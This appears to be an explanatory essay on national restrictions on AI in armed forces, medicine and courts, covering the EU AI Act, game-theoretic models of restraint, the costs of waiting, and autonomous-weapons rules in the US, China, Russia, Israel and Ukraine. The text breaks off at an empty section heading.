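# National restrictions on AI in war, medicine and the courts: what restraint costs and when states can agree on limits

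## What national restrictions on AI use are, and why rivals matter

National restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) are rules by which a state bans AI from certain tasks or sets conditions on its use. Many of the hardest cases come from armed forces, medicine and the courts, where an error can take away a person's life or liberty. Suppose one state requires an officer to approve each strike, a doctor each diagnosis and a judge each judgment, while its rival lets AI decide in all three cases, and both governments know this. The first state may have fewer wrongful killings, misdiagnoses and wrongful convictions, but it may also have slower weapons, later treatments and longer queues at its courts. Whether it keeps its rules will depend on how well they work at home and on how its rival's choice affects it. That effect differs greatly between a battlefield and a hospital.

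A restriction on use is a rule on where or how people may apply an AI system, as distinct from a rule on building it. The European Union made this distinction in July 2026, when it banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits marketing such systems, putting them into service or using them from 2 December 2026, but its preamble leaves providers free to develop the technical capability to generate images. A state that restricts only use can reverse its policy quickly because it can still develop the technology, which makes its restraint easier to maintain but harder for a rival to trust. Restraint means a state's choice not to use AI in a way that it could, whether or not a law requires it. For any one use, the restricting state is the one with the tighter rule, and the deploying state is the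 one with the looser rule.

### Four forms of restriction

Restrictions on use take four forms, and EU law has an example of each.

- A prohibition rules a use out. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU AI Act give the case of software that detects employees' emotions at work, which the Act bans except for medical and safety reasons.
- A human-decision requirement reserves the final decision, or its approval, for a person. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it.
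- Approval before use keeps a system out of service until it has passed a check. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that it meets the Act's requirements before the system goes on the market.
- An exemption frees one kind of user or purpose from a rule that binds the rest. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* leaves out systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

An exemption belongs with the other forms of restriction because it marks where a restriction stops, which a rival will want to know. The forms also have different drawbacks. A state that prohibits a use loses its whole benefit, while requiring approval before use mostly delays the start. Requiring a human decision slows every decision for as long as the rule lasts, which matters little when assessing a tumour but a lot when responding to an incoming missile.

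Legislators mix these forms. The two-person check on biometric matches does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Statutes can also mention humans without requiring a human decision. The general duty in the EU AI Act is for providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, which gives people less control than requiring their approval before anything happens.

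### How the EU AI Act divides uses

The Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive AI law, classifies systems by the risk their use poses. It bans a short list of practices. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or if it serves one of the purposes the Act lists in eight sensitive areas. Courts are one of these areas, and the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives systems that draft judgments as an example. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data, build in human oversight, register the system in an EU database and supply instructions. The Union has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject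 to disclosure rules. The Act places no duties on the remaining systems, which an estimate from the time of the Commission's proposal put at 85% of the total.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes any system that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. Recital 24 of the preamble, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military use. Because the exclusion covers only systems that serve "exclusively" these purposes, a navigation system that a firm sells to both an army and farmers stays under the Act in its civil use. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out that the Act adds to older EU law rather than replacing it, so data-protection rules may still cover some of what the Act excludes, although those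 rules have a national-security exclusion of their own. Neither point applies to a weapon that only soldiers use, and European restraint on such weapons depends on what each member state decides and what it has accepted under international law.

### What a rival's choice does to restraint

Game theory can help explain why a rival's rule can matter. Two states each choose between restraint and use. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, but most of the argument depends only on their order.

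In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by using AI while the other abstains.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State uses AI | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 5 from using AI and 3 from restraint. If its rival uses AI, the state gets 1 from using AI and 0 from restraint. Using AI is the better choice either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as a result in which each side is already giving its best response to the other, so neither gains by changing course alone. Trust does not help, because a state gains 2 by abandoning restraint if it is sure its rival will show restraint, but only 1 if it is sure its rival will use AI. A promise alone therefore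 does not change either state's best choice, and restraint requires a change in the payoffs.

Repeated dealings can give states a reason for restraint. If two states meet again and again, and each would respond to a breach by using the restricted AI from then on, a state that breaches gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). A government that cares about the later rounds therefore has a reason to keep to the limit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argues more generally that defecting is the only rational move in a single round, but not when the rounds repeat indefinitely.

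In the stag hunt, by contrast, each player does best when everyone cooperates. Jervis takes the game from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| State uses AI | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint restraint now gives each state 5, while exploiting the other's restraint gives only 3, so neither state wants to cheat. Each still fears abstaining alone, and if both expect the other to use AI, both will use it and get 1. Joint restraint and joint use are both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what they believe about each other.

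Let p be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 5p on average and use is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p and use is worth 1 + 4p, so use is better whatever the value of p. States in the stag hunt therefore need good evidence that the other side will hold back (assurance), not punishment.

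How much assurance a state needs depends on how much it loses if its rival does not abstain. If a state that abstains alone loses 5 instead of ending up with 0, its expected payoff from restraint is 10p − 5, where p is the probability that the rival also abstains. Restraint is then the better choice only if p exceeds three quarters. Two governments that both prefer joint restraint may still lack that much confidence in each other. In Jervis's account of the hunt, a man may suspect that his neighbour misunderstands the situation, cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or doubts a third man. Voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to defect. States also face the problem that today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

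In a third case, the other state's choice hardly affects one's own result. Suppose a state gets 3 from restraint and 2 from use in some branch of medicine, whatever its neighbour does. It can then set its rule on the merits. If the figures were reversed, restraint would deprive the state's own patients of a benefit, but a neighbour's restraint would not reduce that loss, so a treaty has little to offer either way.

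It is hard for a government to tell whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Officials often use the first label. In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. Fear of being the only one to abstain is present in both games, so it does not justify the label. The games differ in whether a state would rather exploit its rival's restraint than share in it, which is a question of fact about the weapon and the government concerned.

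Governments can also misjudge their choices by leaving out a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it gained a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia gained an offensive one. If both built, the advantages cancelled out, and Britain was no worse off than before except for the money spent. Nicholson favoured building, but he never considered the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Similarly, an official who compares only "we use AI and they do not" with "they use AI and we do not" will always recommend using AI.

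### The security dilemma

A rival's choice matters most in war because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. AI weapons can create the same problem. If a state protects its cities by letting its air defences fire without waiting for an operator, a neighbouring state will notice that the neighbour's missiles now deter less. In the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis names two conditions that soften the dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive postures look different from offensive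 ones. The second condition is unlikely to hold for a rule requiring human decisions, since the same drone can fly with or without the approval step.

The dilemma is worse for some states than for others. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives it more than anything else, and that this fear depends on how much harm a state can absorb. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch disturbances on the Continent and act once an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, with strong powers all around it, could not safely wait. A state in Britain's position can see what its rival does before it responds. Americans disagreed about whether they were in that position before they built the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the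 Soviets got there first. The same question applies to AI. A state that could copy its rival's system within months can restrict its own use and reverse the decision later, while a state that could not is gambling on how its rival will behave.

### Regulatory competition

In civil uses, the pressure comes from regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules because firms, investment or users can go elsewhere. If a diagnostic tool faces two years of review in one country and two months in another, its maker will probably launch in the second country first, and the jobs and early patients will go there too. This makes nobody in the first country less safe, but its health ministry will hear complaints. Competition can also favour stricter rules. The European Commission argues that a lack of trust slows the uptake of AI, and if that is right, a strict rule can attract buyers.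 Legislators can reduce the pressure to loosen rules by tying them to the place of use. The AI Act binds providers anywhere in the world if they sell into the Union or if people there use their system's output, so a firm that moves abroad but keeps its European customers must still comply. Legislators can also make rules for many countries at once. According to a scholarly note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, one motive for it was the fear that member states would each adopt national AI rules. These measures do not work on armies, because they have no customers to lose and will not move abroad.

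### Why no state is simply restrictive or free

A ranking of countries from "restrictive" to "free" would hide most of these differences. The EU restricts AI in workplaces and courts, but its AI Act does not cover targeting systems and places no duties on most civil software. France or Poland can restrict AI in its hospitals under shared EU rules while deploying it in its army under rules it writes alone. Police may be free to use AI in ways that employers are not. A state's position can be mixed even within a single domain. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, a speech to a summit on military AI in Spain, Brekelmans (2026) began with Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, in which 117 drones with AI trained to recognise the aircraft navigated autonomously and identified their targets. He called the operation remarkable and said that AI strengthens every aspect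 of defence, but a few sentences later he called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control.

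## How the cost of waiting grows or fades over time

A government that restricts an AI use can usually lift the rule later, so much of the argument about restraint is about timing. Supporters of a rule hope other countries will find the technology's faults first. Opponents fear those countries will become so good at using AI that a latecomer never catches up. Both can be right about different uses, because what a state loses by waiting depends on how much it can learn from others in the meantime and how much another state's lead harms it.

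### A three-year wait, step by step

Suppose a deploying state starts using an AI system in year 0. In this invented example, the system's benefit is 10 in that year and rises by 2 with each year of use, while the harm from failures starts at 15 and falls by 3 a year until none is left. The net benefit is −5 in year 0, then 0, 5 and 10 in the next three years. The benefit rises and the harm falls through learning by use, which is improvement from operating a system, through data, skill and corrected faults. The assumption that failures are worst at the start has some support from the analysts Geist and Lohn, quoted in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), who expect the riskiest time to be a "break-in period" just after AI makes something new possible.

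A restricting state that waits until year 3 forgoes −5, 0 and 5, which add up to 0, so it loses nothing during the wait itself. Its starting point then depends on the spillover share, s, the part of the deploying state's learning that a late adopter gets without its own years of use. If s = 1, the restricting state enters at 10, level with the deploying state, but if s = 0, it enters at −5, which is 15 behind.

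The table extends the s = 0 case over a longer period, on the assumption that benefits level off at 20 in year 5, when the deploying state's failures also end.

| Year | Deploying state | State that waits, s = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

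The gap narrows once the deploying state has no failures left to remove, and it closes in year 8. By then the late adopter has lost 60 in total, equal to three years of results at the mature level of 20. Without spillover, the late adopter still goes through the early failures, only later.

If benefits rose by 2 a year for ever, the gap would shrink to 6 and stay there. The disadvantage is therefore permanent only if learning does not spread and benefits never level off.

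The losses from a restriction can also grow the longer it stays in force, even if the rule itself doesn't change. With full spillover, a state that waits one or two years ends up 5 better off than the deploying state, because it skips the bad first year. A state that waits three years breaks even. After that, it loses what the system would have produced each year, which is 10 in the fourth year, 15 in the fifth and 20 in every year after that.

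Spillover tends to be high when lessons from earlier use are built into the product. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool in year 3 gets the corrections the maker made after errors elsewhere, though its staff still have to learn how to use it. In war, s may be low because armies have reasons to hide what went wrong with a weapon, but it could be higher for software. Stafford and colleagues cite the point that a thief who copies a cyberweapon's code has a usable weapon without having to build it, as he would with a stolen design for a physical weapon.

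A leading state can also raise s on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### When another state's lead does harm

So far we have assumed that the restricting state cares only about its own results. The rivalry weight, k, measures how much each unit of another state's lead harms the restricting state. It is close to 0 in medicine and can be high in war.

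Set k = 1, so that each point of the rival's lead costs the restricting state one more point. The lead during the wait is 5, in year 2, so the wait now costs 5 even if s = 1. If s = 0, the shortfall of 15 in year 3 costs another 15, which makes 30. The total cost of a three-year wait, with benefits levelling off as before, looks like this:

| | s = 1 | s = 2/3 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0 | 15 | 60 |
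| k = 1 | 5 | 35 | 125 |

Spillover matters more than rivalry in these calculations, because a rival's lead does little harm when spillover keeps it small. The calculations also assume that a state gains nothing from its rival's losses. If the rival's loss in year 0 counted as a gain for the state, it would cancel out the rival's lead in year 2, and waiting with full spillover would again cause no net loss.

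Adding up yearly points measures the harm from waiting better for hospitals than for armies, because a state attacked by its rival in year 4 gets no benefit from a gap that closes in year 8. How much a small lead affects who wins is therefore a separate question from how long the lead lasts. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

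### Waiting when the harm is uncertain

In the example, everyone knows in advance that failures will fall to zero. A real government does not know this, and its uncertainty can be a reason to wait. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would permanently damage the ecology, but if the government waits, it can still build next year. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. By building now, it would give up what economists call the option value of waiting, which is the right to gain if the news is good and to stay out if the news is bad.

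McDonald and Siegel work out the margin. Let V be the present value of the project's benefits, which drifts up and down at random, and let F be its fixed cost. The best rule is to invest once V reaches F × m/(m − 1). The number m is the solution above 1 of the equation

½ × v × m(m − 1) + a × m = r,

where v is the yearly variance of the growth in V, a is its expected growth rate and r is the interest rate. With v = 0.02, a = 0 and r = 0.02, the equation becomes m(m − 1) = 2, so m = 2 and the investor should wait until benefits are twice the cost. A project whose benefits today only just equal its cost looks worthless on a simple comparison, yet the right to undertake it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of that cost. Greater uncertainty raises both the value of the option and the margin.

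The same formula shows how a rival affects the case for waiting. McDonald and Siegel allow for a chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, as when a competitor brings out a better product, and find that this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the chance is 10% a year, r is in effect 0.12, m is 4, and the investor should act once benefits are one and a third times the cost. The risk of losing the opportunity to a rival shrinks the required margin considerably, but leaves some reason to wait.

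McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if the investor could always recover the cost. Uses of AI differ widely in how reversible they are. A hospital can quickly switch off a diagnostic tool, but nobody can undo a missile strike, and a court that quashes a conviction cannot give back the years spent in prison.

Reversing a policy also gets harder the longer it has run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as a task looks likely to be automated. A state that then wants to return to human decisions may find too few people who can make them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can similarly lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model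 as almost impossible to reverse. A government that can still adopt AI later is therefore in a stronger position than one that already uses it and assumes it can stop.

### Who learns while a state waits

In McDonald and Siegel's model, an investor can learn by waiting because the project's value, V, changes whether or not anyone builds. This may not hold for AI. Some faults appear only when thousands of people use a system, so a country that waits while no one else uses the system learns nothing about them.

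*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. The AI may be harmful, and the chance of discovering any harm in the first period equals the scale of use, rising from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

In an invented example, full use of an AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, but the planner sees a 50% chance that the AI is harmful and also does damage of 25. Full use in the first period is therefore worth 10 − 12.5, or −2.5, on average, but it reveals whether the AI is harmful. In the second period the planner stops if it is and otherwise gets 10, which is worth 5 on average. Full use is worth 2.5 overall and staying out is worth 0, so the planner should accept the expected first-period loss in order to learn.

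If the planner cannot stop using the AI, there is an even chance of being stuck with −15 in the second period. That lowers the total to −5, so the planner should stay out. If the chance of harm is 35% instead of 50%, the best course is a partial start. Using the AI at about three-fifths of full scale is worth 3.3, compared with 2.5 for full use at once and 1.25 for waiting until the second period. In Gans's result, whether caution is right depends on two things a ministry can investigate for each use: whether harms come to light without real use, and whether it can withdraw the system if they do.

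Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious answer by assuming that society learns about the risks over time. They find that it is best to adopt a technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

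Both kinds of learning probably happen at once, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models them together. In the model, a firm decides how fast to expand a technology and cannot shrink it afterward. Expanding reveals dangers but risks locking them in, while waiting reveals some dangers but delays the gains. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the product. The regulator knows less than the firm and cares more about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only such policy that the regulator will still want to follow later. With a permanent ban, by contrast, the regulator would want to abandon the policy once good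 news came in.

For a restriction on AI use, this favours a rule that sets a review date and states what evidence would justify wider use. But these three models have a single planner or regulator and no rival state. A rival can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. Its use of AI produces evidence, so a restricting state may be able to learn from the rival's mistakes while keeping its own options open. That works only if much of the evidence reaches the restricting state, and it fails if every country waits for another to go first. A rival may also gain a harmful lead, and fear of that lead can make both sides hurry.

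### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that hurry as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses its level of safety, from none to complete. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI does not work, there is a disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

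When two teams have enmity 1, skill can vary as much as safety, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams know their own skill, or everyone's, the chance rises to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams that know nothing about skill take full precautions and the risk disappears.

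Requiring a human decision resembles safety in this model, since it can prevent errors but reduces speed. The resemblance is limited because Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race that ends for good when somebody wins. No team can wait until it understands the technology better, and nobody learns by using it. The model therefore explains why competitors might cut precautions, but governments cannot use it to estimate how long they can wait without losing much.

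Stafford and colleagues add the choice to wait. In their model, two states each have level 1, 2 or 3 knowledge of a technology, and either may move up a level by chance in each period. A state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win a decisive advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, again called enmity, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster. The technology is safe at level 3.

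Making a dangerous technology safer can raise the total risk. In an example with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states use their most capable version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off. Above 20%, the leader holds off as well, and if the other catches up, both use the safer version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes each attempt safer but gives both states a reason to make one. Below about 17%, further improvements reduce the total risk, because both states are already using the technology as fully as they can.

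*Safety Not Guaranteed* also predicts that a state that has fallen behind will wait to catch up before using the risky technology if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning with what it has. If enmity is high and its basic version works fairly well, it will gamble and use it, then become more careful if it catches up. A state that waits while a hostile rival learns may therefore hold back for some years and then rush to deploy a system it barely understands, which is worse than starting early and carefully. The danger is greatest when a state is moderately far behind, since one too far behind to win has little reason to gamble.

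Yet this model also leaves out learning by use. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate whether or not a state deploys anything, and research costs nothing. A state in the model therefore loses less by waiting than would an army that can learn only from operations. Because one success ends the contest, the model is better suited to a weapon that could decide a war than to a targeting aid that both sides improve every month.

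### Does competition push people out of decisions?

Some researchers fear that, over a longer period, competition could remove human judgment altogether. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, calls the general process value erosion. When giving up something people value improves performance, competition rewards those who give it up. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to human involvement, arguing that firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind firms that hand over control, and that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation would lose ground to those that rely on AI. Decision-makers who resist would eventually lose their positions to those who do not. A long series of small choices, each sensible to the people making it, would be enough to cause this, even without a malicious AI or a jump in AI ability.

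The three-year example shows when that pressure would begin. Suppose a human check loses a state 4 a year through reduced speed and prevents half of the harm from failures. It saves 7.5 in year 0, 6 in year 1 and 4.5 in year 2, so even a state that competes hard has reason to keep it. In year 3 it saves only 3, and from then on the state would do better without it. On these numbers, competition favours human control while the system is unreliable and works against it afterwards. The check may have other merits, such as leaving a person who can answer for the decision, but they don't help the state compete, and they are the merits that value erosion would wear away.

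Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how often this happens. Their argument is strongest for firms in a crowded market, where a slow company can go bankrupt. States rarely disappear because their administration or courts are slow. The argument also assumes that AI will keep producing new gains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. In the waiting model, this is the assumption that benefits never level off. If they do level off, the latecomer catches up. The evidence on war is the strongest test of the claim, because the pressure and the penalty for slowness are both greatest there.

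### Why an early start may count for less

A deploying state gets the improvements in the example only if its people can use the system. Stafford and colleagues note that a state with a working technology might still fail at this because its military integrates the weapon badly into operations, or because the state lacks experienced engineers, computing power or data. Such obstacles are central to the adoption-capacity theory that Horowitz (2010) sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far the armed forces must reorganise. An army that buys autonomous drones but keeps its old command structure may stay near the year 0 level for a long time.

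That weakens the case for rushing, but waiting also carries a risk. Reorganisation takes years, and a restricting state that does not prepare will still have all of it to do when it lifts the rule. It can avoid some of that delay by training staff, running trials and planning procedures while the restriction is in force. If it does this work, a rule on use sets it back less than a rule on building would.

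Ding (2024) argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that, with technologies that have many uses, such as electricity, the lasting advantage went to the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, not necessarily to those that led in invention. Spreading them required a broad supply of engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, a state need not panic when a rival announces a system first. But a restriction on use can slow the spread that Ding thinks matters most. A narrow ban on one weapon or one kind of judgment barely affects how AI spreads through an economy, while broad approval rules that hold back thousands of ordinary uses could set a country back more than missing an invention would.

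The rival may also adopt AI more slowly than its laws allow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work because people must understand and trust a system before relying on it. Their claim is about adoption, so rapid gains in AI capabilities alone would not refute it. If they are right, doctors and judges in a country with no formal restriction may still hardly use AI, and the country's lead in experience will be much smaller than the difference in rules suggests. A restricting state should therefore measure a rival's lead in years of use rather than years since legalisation. In the waiting model, a rival that legalised a system three years ago but began using it a year ago has one year of learning, so a late adopter with no spillover would enter 5 points behind it instead of 15.

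## What limits on autonomous weapons cost armed forces

An army that requires a human decision before each attack may react more slowly, lose drones when jamming cuts their radio links, and need more people for the same number of strikes. The size of these disadvantages depends on which decision a person must make. Requiring an officer to choose the target has very different effects from requiring a pilot to stay in control until impact.

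### The rules in five countries

The United States has one of the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it.

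The directive requires approval before a weapon is used. It does not require a human decision, although many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the earlier version by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the adoption-capacity theory, ran the office that revised the directive in 2023. He told reporters that the new text prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive also has wide exemptions. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review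 in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict it is in practice.

In 2026 the Trump administration set out to speed up military use of AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text described here is a baseline that the Pentagon may change often. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic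 senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing.

Some in Congress want to write the limits into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require weapons to allow supervision and manual control and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang points out that the same draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

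China has a ban in principle, but it covers very little. In a 2022 working paper for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, China defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five features to count as unacceptable, so one with an off switch would not. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately, so China can support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

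Russia and Israel both hold that the existing laws of war are sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Russia has gone furthest towards a drone that can complete an attack alone, with its V2U, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Israel has for decades built the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. The Harpy is autonomous under the American definition because no operator picks the individual radar, though it can attack only radars.

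Ukraine's limits come more from its technology and habits of command than from any published ban. In a typical strike by either side in the war, a commander still decides whether to attack. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) adds that drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Anews points out that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a given attack, so it is hard to establish how often drones choose their own targets.

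### When the supplier sets the limit

Companies that make AI can also limit its military use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. After the company rejected contract terms removing these limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes in February and March 2026. Two courts have since reached different results. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case focuses on adversaries who act maliciously, while the one before the appeals court in Washington covers "any person" able to disrupt a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first designation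 was unlawful. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary, and that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. After the ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies could still buy it. Lin's order remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering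 a further appeal.

The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which troops depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the policy as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier's limits are therefore a weak basis for national restraint, at least in the United States, because they can remove that company's model from a weapon but can't stop the Pentagon from buying another.

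### Reaction time

Speed is the most familiar argument for autonomy, and it is a strong one in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds. If an officer needs eight seconds to check and approve each shot, he can approve ten at most, and fewer in practice because the interceptors need time to reach their targets. Against 20 missiles, the approval rule alone would let half through.

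If a rule lets the system fire by itself while an officer watches and can stop it, the officer's speed doesn't limit how many incoming missiles the system can engage, because the officer only has to act when something looks wrong. Directive 3000.09 exempts this arrangement from senior review. The United States has therefore already given up the limit that would hurt its forces most, under a policy that many people regard as restrictive.

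The argument is weaker for other kinds of air attack. CSIS reports that in October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour and takes almost 17 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, which gives a person ample time to approve a shot. These drones are difficult for defenders because there are so many of them, and more crews or cheaper interceptors can help.

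An attacker usually has even more time. Staff may prepare a strike on a bridge for hours or days, so a minute for an officer's approval barely changes the result. A mobile rocket launcher is a harder case because it may fire and drive away within minutes. If approval has to go up several levels of command, the launcher will be gone. The army can avoid that delay and still require a person's approval by giving the authority to someone closer to the target.

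### The radio link

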